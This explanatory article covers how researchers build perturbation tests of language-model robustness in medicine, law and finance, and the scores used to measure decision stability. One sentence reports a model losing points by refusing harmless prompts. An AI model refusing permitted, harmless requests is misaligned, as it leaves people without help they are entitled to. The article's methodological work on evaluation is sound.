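# How language-model accuracy falls on altered inputs in medicine, law and finance, and which tests detect it

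## What a shifted input is and how a perturbation test is built

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and produce text in reply to a request. Patients, doctors, lawyers and analysts now ask them about real cases, such as whether a symptom needs an appointment, which statute covers an act, or what a company earned before tax. Developers mostly judge a model's fitness for such work by its score on a fixed set of questions. That score doesn't show whether the model would have given the same answers if the same cases had been worded differently, included other details, or come from other people, which is what robustness testing tries to find out.

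Suppose a clinic receives this message:

> I'm 34 and I've had a sore throat for two days. No fever, and I can eat and drink. Do I need to come in?

Sensible advice would be to stay at home, treat the pain and wait a few days. Now take three altered versions of the message.

- Reworded: "34 here, throat's been sore 2 days now. no temperature, eating and drinking ok. should i come in??"
- Padded: the original, plus "I'm working from the kitchen table this week because my daughter's nursery has shut."
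- One fact changed: the original, except that "I can eat and drink" becomes "I can't swallow even water."

The advice should stay the same after the rewording and the padding, since a nurse would learn nothing new about the throat from either. The changed fact should reverse the advice, because an adult who cannot swallow water needs urgent care.

Researchers call such a deliberate, controlled edit a perturbation. It is label-preserving if the correct answer (the "label") stays the same, and label-changing if it alters a material fact or rule so that a different answer becomes correct. In *Which Changes Matter?*, a study of Chinese criminal law, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) write the requirement for each type as an equation. Given a case *x* and an edit τ, a sound model *f* satisfies f(τ(x)) = f(x) if the edit is label-preserving, and f(τ(x)) = y_τ if it is label-changing, where y_τ is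 the new correct answer. A test needs both types of edit, because a program that replied "stay at home" to every message would never change its answer when a message was reworded, but would also wrongly give that answer to the person who cannot swallow.

### Three forms of distribution shift

Perturbation tests exist because of the broader problem of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. Statisticians write *p* for the probability distribution of inputs *x* and correct outcomes *y* in the development data, and *q* for their distribution in use. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the usual definitions of three forms of shift, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same three to large general-purpose models.

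In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes (q(x) ≠ p(x)), but the right outcome for any given input does not (q(y|x) = p(y|x)). In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the outcome frequencies change (q(y) ≠ p(y)), but the distribution of inputs within each outcome stays the same (q(x|y) = p(x|y)). In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but their relation to the outcomes changes (q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x)), so an answer that was right before can now be wrong.

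| | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | A model learns from coughs that hospitals recorded, then receives coughs that patients record on their phones | A tool built on appeal judgments receives tenants' own emails | A tool built on typed annual reports receives scans |
| Changed outcome frequencies | In January a larger share of coughing patients have influenza | After a police campaign, a larger share of a court's files are drink-driving cases | In a downturn a larger share of borrowers default |
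| Changed relation | A new guideline lowers the blood pressure that counts as hypertension | A legislature raises the sum at which theft becomes a serious offence | A lender lowers the debt it accepts at a given income |

The cough recordings are an example from *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025). The other cases are hypothetical and simpler than real ones. A real downturn raises defaults and also changes who applies for credit, so two forms of shift occur together.

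The distinction matters because the remedies differ. For changed inputs, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a classic remedy, which is to weight each training example by q(x)/p(x) so that the examples most like the new data count for more. This requires knowing both the training distribution p and the new distribution q.

### Why researchers edit cases instead of measuring the shift

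An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that was rare or absent in a model's training data, so showing that an input qualifies requires knowing what those data were. For a commercial language model, nobody outside the company knows. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detecting such inputs, lists three obstacles: the training data are proprietary, they are so broad that good examples from outside them are hard to find, and training runs through several phases, which makes it ambiguous which data define the distribution.

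Disclosure would not solve every problem with measuring shift. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, point out that every measure of distance between two bodies of text is a proxy, because text has no known true distribution to compare against. They also object that earlier robustness studies generally assumed a shift without measuring it. A 2022 review, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, had already added a category called "assumed shift" to help place studies that fitted none of its main types. Seegmiller and Preum measured shift in real user prompts, which they could do because they ran the last stage of training on data they chose.

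Testers can be certain that an input is new to a model when they know everything the model was trained on. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typing errors. The researchers then added one typo to each of a chosen share of the words. Typos are out of distribution for that model, but not for a model trained on much of the internet. A hospital that rents the second kind of model cannot retrain it from scratch to be certain which other inputs are new to it.

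Conversely, a model can look robust only because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns. In the extreme case, called contamination, the training data include the test questions or their answers.

A perturbation test compares the model's answer on a case with its answer on an edited version of that case, so the tester does not need to know what the training data contained. If both versions call for the same decision and the model gives two different ones, something other than the merits of the case changed the answer. A changed answer shows that the wording mattered, but not that it was unfamiliar to the model. The version of the sore-throat message with no capitals and two question marks may well be closer to what the model learned from than the tidy original.

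Perturbation tests can imitate only two of the three forms of shift. Label-preserving edits imitate changed inputs on a small scale. Editing a rule that comes with the case, such as a theft threshold in a statute, imitates a changed relation between the input and the correct answer. Edits can't imitate changed outcome frequencies, because editing one patient's message doesn't make influenza more common in the town. To test the effect of changed frequencies, researchers need real records from different places or times.

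Medicine, law and finance suit paired tests of this kind because their decisions have large consequences for the person concerned and are expected to treat like cases alike. Chen and colleagues write that, under the rule of law, courts should treat similar cases alike, distinguish different ones for legal reasons, and reach conclusions that a reader can trace to explicit rules. Triage and lending have looser versions of the same duty. Two patients with the same throat symptoms should get the same advice however well they spell, and two applicants with the same income and debts should get the same terms. All three fields also keep records, such as charts, judgments and loan files, that others can examine later. An auditor who finds two materially identical files with different decisions has found a fault without having to settle which decision was right. A perturbation test deliberately creates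 such pairs to look for the same kind of fault.

### Building the test

A perturbation test starts with source cases, which limit what the test can show. Exam questions have agreed answers, but they are public, so models may have been trained on them. New cases avoid that risk but cost more to produce. For *MamaBench*, Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026) had a three-member clinical team write 434 first-person narratives about mothers and children in the voice of a patient or parent. Templates are cheaper, and Chen and colleagues used standard fact patterns to assemble 8,000 criminal cases. These cases average 135 Chinese characters, against 889 in the court records the same team used elsewhere, so they are easier to control but lack the clutter of real files.

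A source case must also have a clear answer before anyone edits it, and it must suit the planned edit. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) built *MedMisBench* by inserting false medical claims into questions. To filter the candidate questions, they had a language model make more than half a million judgments about whether a given type of false claim could apply naturally to a given question without making a wrong answer right. They kept 10,932 questions.

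The next step is to write down the edit rules, with examples, so that another team could apply them. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a physician-annotated benchmark for triage, sets out its rules in detail. The rule for a more emphatic tone allows one or two intensifiers per sentence and forbids capitals and prefixes such as "URGENT". The rule for a hesitant tone permits words like "maybe" and "I think" but forbids stacking them. Before swapping a patient's sex, the team removed every case that contained a word from a list of sex-related terms. The list includes "thyroid" and "period", so it surely discards some harmless cases, but that is better than keeping risky ones.

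Rules of this kind depend on a judgment about which details are material, and specialists do not always agree. Gourabathina and colleagues treat a swap of the patient's sex as an edit that should not matter, once the filter has run. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, class age and sex swaps as edits that change the clinical evidence, reasoning that both help with diagnosis. Both positions are defensible, but a model that changes its answer after such a swap looks biased under the first set of rules and attentive under the second. In law, the statute decides more of these questions, and it sometimes gives weight to details that a lay reader would take for background. In one of Chen and colleagues' paired cases, adding that the suspect turned himself in makes a further article of the criminal code apply, which changes the correct answer.

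A program can then produce the mechanical variants (typos, spacing, capitals, swapped digits), while changes of wording or tone usually need a language model; Gourabathina and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Both methods can be hard to repeat. If every team writes its own typo generator, small differences between generators make the results hard to compare. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes an open-source IBM toolkit meant to fix this, with a catalogue of 68 edits in 11 families. Given the same text, edit name and seed (a number that fixes the random choices), the toolkit produces identical output every time for the mechanical edits. A language model's edits may vary between runs, so the practical solution is to generate them once and keep the result. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) did this by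 matching each question with a false health claim and saving the matches in a fixed file.

Zhou and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the model that wrote the insertions. They regenerated 600 items with GPT-5.4 in place of Gemini 3 Flash. The false claims overturned 63.8% of the originally correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, an early 2026 model, with one writing model and 63.0% with the other.

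The first check on the variants is whether each edit changed the input. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes "silent no-ops", edits that run without error and change nothing. A substitution rule may look for a phrase that the case does not contain, or the program may write the edit into a field that never reaches the model. Each no-op is then counted as a case on which the model held steady. One of the edits that Xu and colleagues wrote changes time phrases, and it applied to only about 1% of the exam questions. They excluded the other 99%, which would have made every model look almost unaffected by the edit.

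A script can then confirm that the edit changed only what it should. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026), a study in mathematics, compared 2,637 edited inputs with their originals character by character and found exactly one altered stretch in each. It also checked 2,976 inputs in which whole passages had been reworded. Every number and symbol was unchanged in 96.4% of them, and the rest differed only in formatting. The same check would work for a drug dose or a loan amount.

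Checking whether a reworded text still means the same thing is harder to automate. Tran used a second language model, Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), to compare 313 pairs of texts. It labelled the meaning unchanged in every formatting and padding edit, in 74% of word-level edits, and in 67% on average across all the edits that are supposed to preserve meaning. The figure was 15% for edits meant to change the content, so the labels do distinguish the two groups. Texts with an emotional or personal preamble also scored low, and Tran thinks there was good reason to label them as different messages. This casts some doubt on triage studies that treat a change of tone as harmless, though adding a few intensifiers to a message alters it less than adding a new opening.

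Finally, the tester pairs each variant with its original and runs the model on both. Chen and colleagues record what an auditor would later need for each pair: an identifier, the original and edited texts, the rules applied, whether the correct answer should change, and the applicable statutes before and after the edit. Their published example applies three edits to a bribery case at once, adding an intermediary, a benefit and a surrender. This is a weakness because, if the model's answer goes wrong, a tester cannot tell from the pair which edit was responsible. Tran's toolkit applies one edit per call for that reason.

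The public-health study uses two simple scores. The accuracy drop is the share of correct answers on the originals (clean accuracy) minus the share on the edited versions. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the model's answer differs between the two versions, whether or not either answer is right. If, in a hundred cases, an edit makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct, the accuracy drop is zero but the flip rate is at least 20%. For label-changing edits, an unchanged answer counts as the failure.

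### When the edit changes the case by accident

A perturbation test works only if the tester knows how the edit affects the correct answer. In the padded message, for example, the language model that wrote the padding could have added that the nursery shut "because half the class has scarlet fever". This would still read like small talk, but it would also mean that the patient's child had been among children with a streptococcal infection, a common cause of sore throats that doctors treat with antibiotics. If the tested model then recommended an appointment, it would be responding correctly to the new information, but the test would record a failure.

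An edit that unintentionally changes the case is the main threat to the validity of these tests, because a justified change of answer then looks like the failure the tester is looking for. Zhou and colleagues therefore count a changed answer against the model only if the added text is plausible, applies to the question, and does not make the wrong option correct. An edit meant to change the correct answer can also leave it the same. Xu and colleagues give the example of replacing "acute" with "chronic" in a question about the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. The edit changes the clinical content, but the question's writers would still accept the original answer, so a model that keeps it has not clearly ignored the edit.

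The most direct safeguard is to have experts read the edited cases. Zhou and colleagues recruited a panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers from seven countries. In 84.3% of 89 item reviews, the panel found that the correct answer was still correct after the insertion. With so few reviews, the true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 90%. Part of the shortfall may have come from the original questions, since only 86.5% of the reviews found that the original had one clear best answer. These problems don't overturn a large effect, but a difference of a few points between two models on such a test could be an artefact of bad items.

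Experts can disagree about whether an edit changes the correct answer. Xu and colleagues gave 197 edited questions to two board-certified clinicians and asked whether the correct answer had changed. In no case did both say that it clearly had, and for 98.5% of the questions both chose either "no change" or "ambiguous". That figure pools the two replies, so it includes questions on which one clinician chose "no change" and the other "ambiguous". When the three possible replies were kept separate, agreement was weak, with a kappa of 0.25 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Two clinicians had earlier agreed perfectly about which kinds of edit alter clinical evidence, but they disagreed when they had to decide whether a particular answer was still correct.

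Review is also slow and expensive. For *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), clinicians earned $60 an hour and took about five minutes per case, or about $5 per reading, which explains why most teams have experts read only a sample. It is hard to say how many flawed cases go unread as a result. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), physicians read all 110 candidate cases that had reached the final stage and rejected 60. A language model had written those cases from scratch rather than editing sound ones, so the figure does not carry over directly, but it is a reason not to skip the review.

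Another way to check whether an edit changes the correct answer is to have experts decide the original and edited cases, rather than asking them about the edit. Gourabathina and colleagues had three physicians decide each version of a case, and no physician saw two versions of the same one. They then repeated their analysis on the cases where the physicians' majority decision was the same before and after the edit. With this method, nobody has to judge whether two texts are clinically equivalent. The analysis tests whether the model changed its recommendation when physicians reading the same texts did not change their majority decision.

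The decisions are yes or no, and the team acknowledges that a yes for both versions does not prove that the rewrite left the case unchanged. Two messages can both justify a visit even if one patient should come today and the other next month. Different doctors also read the two versions, so some majority decisions will have changed because the readers changed, and the filter discards those pairs even though the edit was sound. The remaining cases are probably more clear-cut on average.

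When the answer is a calculation, a program can guarantee that an edit leaves it unchanged. Larsen, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *V-FiLLM*, generate financial questions from small trees of arithmetic over a table. For example, the tree for a company's operating income subtracts the cost of goods sold from revenue and then subtracts operating expenses. The program computes the answer and writes the question from the same tree, so no human or model labels anything. The tree also identifies the cells the answer depends on. The edits blank out, corrupt or swap only the other cells, so the correct number cannot change. However, the program cannot guarantee that answering is still the right thing to do. A careful analyst who found "ERROR" scattered through a statement might send it back, and the scoring would mark her wrong. *TrustDABench* (2026) allows for that response by including questions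 that have become unanswerable, for instance because two values for the same fact conflict. The model that constructs these questions is instructed to inspect the actual files with code and to confirm that the original question had an answer.

Few clinical decisions can be reduced to arithmetic, but some legal decisions can be partly computed. Chen and colleagues translate articles of the Chinese criminal code into logical conditions. A solver, a program that checks whether conditions can all hold together, then tests them against the facts of a case. It can compute, for example, whether a stolen sum exceeds a threshold. However, a language model helps to draft the translation, and language models also extract the facts, including whether the suspect acted with intent.

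## How decision stability is measured

Several scores can summarise a model's answers to the original and edited versions of a set of cases, and they can give quite different impressions of the same model. For example, a model might answer 100 cases once in their original form and once after a label-preserving edit. It gets 90 of the originals right. After the edit, 7 of those 90 answers become wrong. Of the 10 answers that were originally wrong, 5 become right, 2 change to a different wrong answer and 3 stay the same.

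### Scores that count changed answers

In the table below, RR is the number of cases the model gets right on both versions (83), RW the number that go from right to wrong (7), and WR the number that go from wrong to right (5). D is the number that change from one wrong answer to another (2), and N is the total (100).

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | (RR + RW) / N | 90% |
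| Accuracy drop | (RW − WR) / N | 2 points |
| Flip rate | (RW + WR + D) / N | 14% |
| Invariance | 1 − flip rate | 86% |
| One-way flips (right to wrong) | RW / N | 7% |
| Retention of initially correct answers | RR / (RR + RW) | 83/90, or 92.2% |
| Accuracy on every version | RR / N | 83% |

The accuracy drop measures how many more wrong answers an institution can expect overall, but it doesn't show that seven people lost a correct answer and five others gained one.

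The flip rate includes all 14 changes, even the two that don't affect accuracy. It also needs no answer key, so *The MedPerturb Dataset* could use it, under the name "percent change", on triage questions with no answer marked as correct. However, it doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse, so a model that corrected 14 mistakes would have the same flip rate as one that made 14 new ones. It also depends on how many answers are available. On a yes-or-no question, a wrong answer can only change to the right one, whereas a model that picks from hundreds of statutes can also switch from one wrong answer to another. This makes it hard to compare flip rates from triage tests with those from statute tests.

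Some studies use the word "flip" only for changes from right to wrong. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) counts a flip when a model solves the original arithmetic problem but misses the reworded one. By that definition, the example has 7% flips, half the figure in the table. This count shows how often the edit turns a right answer wrong, but without the wrong-to-right changes, a reader cannot tell whether the edit makes the model less accurate overall or just changes its answers in both directions.

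Stability measures also differ in their denominators. Chen and colleagues define an "attack success rate" as the share of initially correct answers that turn wrong, which is 7/90 here, or 7.8%. Their "clean-correct retention rate" divides by all the pairs, so it would be 83% here, rather than the 92.2% obtained by dividing by the initially correct cases. On their definition, a model that was seldom right on the originals has low retention even if the edit changes none of its answers. Dividing by the initially correct cases avoids this problem but leaves out the ten cases that the model first got wrong, including those it got right after the edit.

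### Could the net change be chance?

A loss of 2 points in a hundred cases might be luck. The usual check is a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, and which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends for comparing two sets of predictions on the same items. It sets aside every case whose correctness did not change. If the edit has no net effect, each of the remaining 12 cases is equally likely to go either way, so the number that turn wrong behaves like the number of heads in 12 tosses of a fair coin. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses the exact version of the test, which adds up the probabilities of every split at least as uneven as the observed one:

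p = 2 × [C(12,0) + C(12,1) + … + C(12,5)] / 2¹² = 2 × 1,586 / 4,096 ≈ 0.77

Here C(12,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 12. If the edit had no real effect, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 5 would occur about 77% of the time, so the example contains no evidence of a net loss. Testers who hypothesize in advance that an edit does harm can use a one-sided test, as *ARGORA* (2026) does for the claim that structured argument between models repairs more errors than it causes. The one-sided p-value here is 0.39, which is still no evidence of a net loss.

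McNemar's test detects whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a worked example in which a repair method fixes 8 answers out of 20 and breaks 1, which gives a p-value of about 0.04 from only nine changed cases. If an edit to 1,000 cases instead turned 100 correct answers wrong and 100 wrong answers right, the p-value would be 1, although a fifth of the decisions had changed. A very unstable model can therefore produce a high p-value, so a study that reports only this test has not measured stability.

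Measuring a net loss takes fewer cases with a paired design, which matters because expert-reviewed cases are expensive. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models on shared questions and found that a formula treating the two sets of answers as independent required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test. Pairing reduces the number of cases needed by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of right-or-wrong marks. In the example, ρ is 0.39, so the factor is about 1.6.

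Anyone who tests many edits will get some significant results by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, the 68 edits in Tran's toolkit could produce three or four false alarms on a model that none of them affected. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of how the order of multiple-choice options affects a model's answers, made 36 comparisons per benchmark and used the Holm correction, which requires a smaller p-value as the number of comparisons grows.

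### Requiring every answer to be right

A patient who asks a clinic the same question twice, in different words, needs good advice both times. The last row of the table scores this for a single edit, and the same score can be extended to more versions of a prompt and to repeated runs. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families, each with one seed prompt and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times.

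If a model gets c of its n = 6 runs right, the scores for one prompt are:

- single-try accuracy = c / n
- right at least once in four tries = 1 − C(n − c, 4) / C(n, 4)
- right four times out of four = C(c, 4) / C(n, 4)

The family score multiplies together each of the four prompts' chances of being answered correctly four times out of four, so it estimates the probability of sixteen correct answers in a row. If a model answers one prompt correctly in five of six runs, its single-try accuracy on that prompt is 83%, and any four of those runs include at least one correct answer. The chance that all four are correct is only 5/15, or 33%. Even if the model always answers the other three prompts correctly, the family score is still 33%.

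| Model | Single-try accuracy | Right on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The first four are among the strongest models in use in December 2026, and the fifth is a small, fast model from July. The five best models in the study scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the family score. Differences between models also widened on the family score. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points there, although 4.4 points of its shortfall came from refusing harmless prompts.

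The score falls partly because getting sixteen answers right is harder than getting one right. If errors occurred at random, a model with 91.2% accuracy would get all sixteen right only about 23% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 63.0% of the time because its errors clustered on particular prompts. Averaged across the models, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six runs and half from prompts that it sometimes got right. Rerunning only one wording would reveal intermittent errors on that wording but might miss persistent errors on another. Among the top twelve models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one of their four prompts, and the seed (the original wording) was the most-failed prompt about as often as expected by chance, so testing the seed alone would usually have missed the problem.

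These percentages do not apply to ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in an earlier panel had failed it. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the text-only families. Scores also depend on the reasoning effort a user selects. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.1% at low effort and 80.5% at high effort. The family scores have no human baseline, because individual people, who got 90.8% of the seed prompts right, were not asked to answer the variants or repeat the exercise.

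For legal and financial tests, the family score has an important advantage over the flip rate. Some variants have a different correct answer from their seed, for example because a picture contains a different number of objects. A flip rate would count a correct change of answer as instability, whereas the family score checks each answer against that variant's own answer key. The family score therefore requires a key for every variant.

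### Average change and the worst cases

If a model is right on some runs and wrong on others, one answer per version is a poor record of what an edit did. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, therefore work with the probability of a correct answer, which they estimate from repeated runs. They put irrelevant text in front of exam questions and compared the results with those for the questions alone. Write s(i,0) for the probability that the model answers question i correctly on its own, and s(i,j) for the probability when irrelevant text j comes first. With M different texts, the change for question i is

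Δᵢ = [s(i,1) + … + s(i,M)] / M − s(i,0)

Instability (INS) is the average size of the change, regardless of its sign, over all N questions:

INS = (|Δ₁| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

Worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the average loss on the questions with the largest losses. The tester ranks the questions by their change, Δᵢ, averages the lowest K% and reverses the sign, so that a loss becomes a positive number. Zhang and colleagues use the lowest 10%.

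Suppose the chance of a correct answer changes by −0.6, +0.5, 0 and +0.1 in four cases. The mean change is 0, so average accuracy stays the same. INS is (0.6 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3, so the chance of a correct answer moved by 30 points on average. The worst quarter is the single case that lost 0.6, so WTD is 0.6. In that case, a patient's chance of receiving correct advice might have fallen from 90% to 30%.

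INS counts gains and losses that would cancel in an average, but it does not distinguish between them. If the four changes had been +0.6, +0.5, 0 and +0.1, INS would still be 0.3, while WTD for the worst quarter would be 0, so the two scores should be reported together. Both scores average over the M texts before measuring the size of the change, so they can miss opposite effects on the same question. If one irrelevant paragraph raises a question's accuracy by 40 points and another lowers it by 40, Δᵢ is 0 and the question looks stable. Both scores also miss changes from one wrong answer to another, as well as ordinary inconsistency. A model that is right half the time both with and without the extra text counts as stable, even though its answers are unreliable.

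### Subtracting the noise floor

Many language models choose each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. Suppose a model tells a patient to come in on 30% of runs. If a tester runs the identical message twice, the two answers will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). If an edit to the message raises the share to 60%, the answers to the original and edited versions will differ 54% of the time (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6). Reporting a 54% flip rate would be accurate, but most of those flips would have occurred without the edit. To account for this, testers can run the unedited input again and report how often the answer changes then.

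Retention also needs to be checked by running the identical text twice, because it can fall below 100% with no edit at all. Some of the cases a model gets right on the first run are lucky, and it will get some of those wrong on the second. Han and colleagues avoid most of this noise by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next word. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it shows only the most probable answer, not how close the alternatives were.

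Repeated runs reduce the noise in INS and WTD but do not remove it. Zhang and colleagues ran each question 20 times alone and 20 times with irrelevant text (twice with each of ten texts). If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly under both conditions, its accuracy in the two batches of 20 runs will differ by about 13 percentage points on average by chance. INS ignores the sign of these differences, so it counts them all as changes. WTD is affected more because it selects the questions where accuracy appears to have fallen most, and some of those falls are due to chance.

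To estimate how much of each score is noise, Zhang and colleagues simulate an experiment in which the irrelevant text has no effect. From the 20 runs of each question without irrelevant text, they draw, with replacement, one batch to serve as the baseline and ten to stand in for the ten irrelevant texts. They then calculate INS and WTD as if the batches came from different conditions. They repeat this 1,000 times and subtract the average, called the noise floor, from the observed score. For GPT-5.5, which the GPT-6 series has since overtaken, the observed INS on a broad multiple-choice exam was 4.6 points and the floor was 2.2, which leaves 2.4. The observed WTD was 20.6 points and the floor was 10.6. About half of each raw score was noise, so uncorrected scores may mostly reflect a study's sample size.

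Subtraction is a rough correction because it removes the average floor even from questions where an edit has a large effect. On those questions, random variation is as likely to shrink the apparent change as to enlarge it, so there is little inflation to remove. Zhang and colleagues also estimate WTD by splitting the runs in half, using one half to pick the worst questions and the other to measure their loss. Random variation in the first half does not carry over to the second, so the measured loss is an unbiased estimate for the selected questions. This method gives 12.0 points for GPT-5.5, compared with 10.0 after subtraction.

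### Comparing distributions of answers

All these scores need answers that a program can label as right or wrong, or at least as the same or different. Many real outputs are paragraphs of advice, and two paragraphs will almost never match word for word. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test for such outputs. They start from the same objection to single runs, which is that one answer to each version cannot show whether a difference came from the edit or from chance. Their test compares many answers to each version:

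1. Draw k answers to the original text and k answers to the edited text.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), and measure the similarity of two answers by the angle between their lists.
3. Collect the similarities among the original answers, which show how much the model varies on its own. Then collect the similarities between original and edited answers.
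4. Calculate how far apart these two sets of similarities are. The published version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and has a fixed maximum. This is the effect size.
5. Pool the 2k answers, deal them at random into two groups of k, and recalculate the divergence. After B such shuffles, the p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with a divergence at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

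The shuffling works because, if the edit had no effect, answers from the different versions would be interchangeable. It also needs no new calls to the model, which are usually the main expense. An outside auditor could run the test on a commercial product because it doesn't require an answer key or access to the model's internal workings.

The embedding test gives a less specific result than a flip rate. A small p-value shows that the answers have changed in meaning, and the divergence shows by how much, but neither shows whether the advice became worse. A large p-value means only that the test detected no shift in the chosen similarity measure. Rauba and colleagues state this limit, and they assume that the embedding tracks what people would regard as similar in meaning. That assumption is weakest for the highest-stakes advice. For example, "take ibuprofen" and "do not take ibuprofen" share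 most of their words, so an embedding may place them close together. For a triage or lending decision, it is safer to extract the decision from each answer and compare how often each decision occurs, and to use the embedding test only for the accompanying explanation.

### Why a constant answer looks perfect

If the program that replies "stay at home" to every message receives 100 messages, of which 85 call for staying at home and 15 for a visit, it is right 85% of the time. Under label-preserving edits, its accuracy drop, flip rate, INS and WTD are all zero and its retention is 100%, even though it tells all 15 patients who need a visit to stay at home.

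The simplest safeguard is to compare a model's accuracy with this majority-class baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy within each class, is a better safeguard. The constant program gets (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the same as a coin toss. A model that is right about 70 of the 85 who should stay at home and 14 of the 15 who need a visit has an ordinary accuracy of 84%, one percentage point below the constant program, but a balanced accuracy of 88%.

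Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two sets of answers would match if each kept its overall proportions but the two were unrelated. The constant program agrees with the correct decisions 85% of the time, and its expected agreement is also 85%, so its kappa is 0. The other model has a kappa of about 0.55. Kappa is useful wherever raw agreement might overstate how well two sets of answers match. In *Humanity's First Exam*, two language models sorted wrong answers by cause and agreed on 84% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. The two figures are close because there were many possible causes, so expected agreement was low. If two reviewers each labeled 90% of edits "no change" and the rest "changed", expected agreement would be 82%, and 84% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.11.

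A method can also be stable by design. *A, B, C, or Stable?* includes one in which the model writes its answer before seeing the options, and a program then picks the option closest in meaning. Shuffling the options cannot change the choice, so the flip rate is zero regardless of accuracy.

Low accuracy can also make a model look misleadingly stable. This is a floor effect: a model that gets few questions right has few correct answers to lose. Zhang and colleagues give the example of GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, which answered only 3.8% of the questions on a very difficult exam correctly. Its INS there was 1.0 point, lower than that of much stronger models on easier exams, but its accuracy could not have fallen by more than 3.8 points whatever text preceded the questions. Stability scores are comparable only between models with similar clean accuracy on the same cases, so readers cannot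 interpret them if a paper omits clean accuracy.

Mutual information, which *The MedPerturb Dataset* uses to compare the decisions of medical students with those of models, handles a constant answer differently. It measures how much a decision on the original reveals about the decision on the edited version:

MI = Σ P(a,b) × log [P(a,b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

The sum runs over every pair of decisions, a on the original input and b on the edited one. P(a,b) is the share of cases with that pair, P(a) is the share with decision a on the original, and P(b) is the share with decision b on the edit. A program that always gives the same decision scores zero, because its decision on the edit can be predicted without knowing its decision on the original. A program therefore can't score well by never changing its answer, but a low score does not establish that its decisions are unstable.

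The mutual information between a model's decisions before and after an edit depends heavily on how evenly the model divides its decisions. Suppose one tool advises self-care for 50 of 100 patients, and an edit reverses two of its decisions in each direction. It scores 0.76 bits. A second tool advises self-care for only 4 of the 100 patients, and the edit changes none of its decisions, yet it scores 0.24 bits, the maximum for that split. A tool that split its decisions evenly and then reversed every one would score the maximum of 1 bit, because its old decisions would predict the new ones perfectly.

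The study found lower mutual information for models than for medical students, but some of that gap may come from a lower limit on the models' possible scores. The models, which date from 2023 and 2024, almost never recommended self-care and almost always recommended tests or referrals, which limited how high their mutual information could be. Dividing the mutual information by its maximum for the given proportions of recommendations would help, as would reporting the flip rate beside it.

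### When the answer should change

Label-changing edits are the obvious way to expose a constant answer, but the choice of score matters here too. Chen and colleagues define "change alignment" as the share of label-changing pairs in which the model's answer changes:

Align = average of 1[f(τ(x)) ≠ f(x)]

The bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Any change of answer earns credit, including a change to another wrong answer. A program that picked one of 20 statutes at random for every version of every case would change its answer 95% of the time, so its alignment would be 95%, but it would name the correct statute in 5% of cases.

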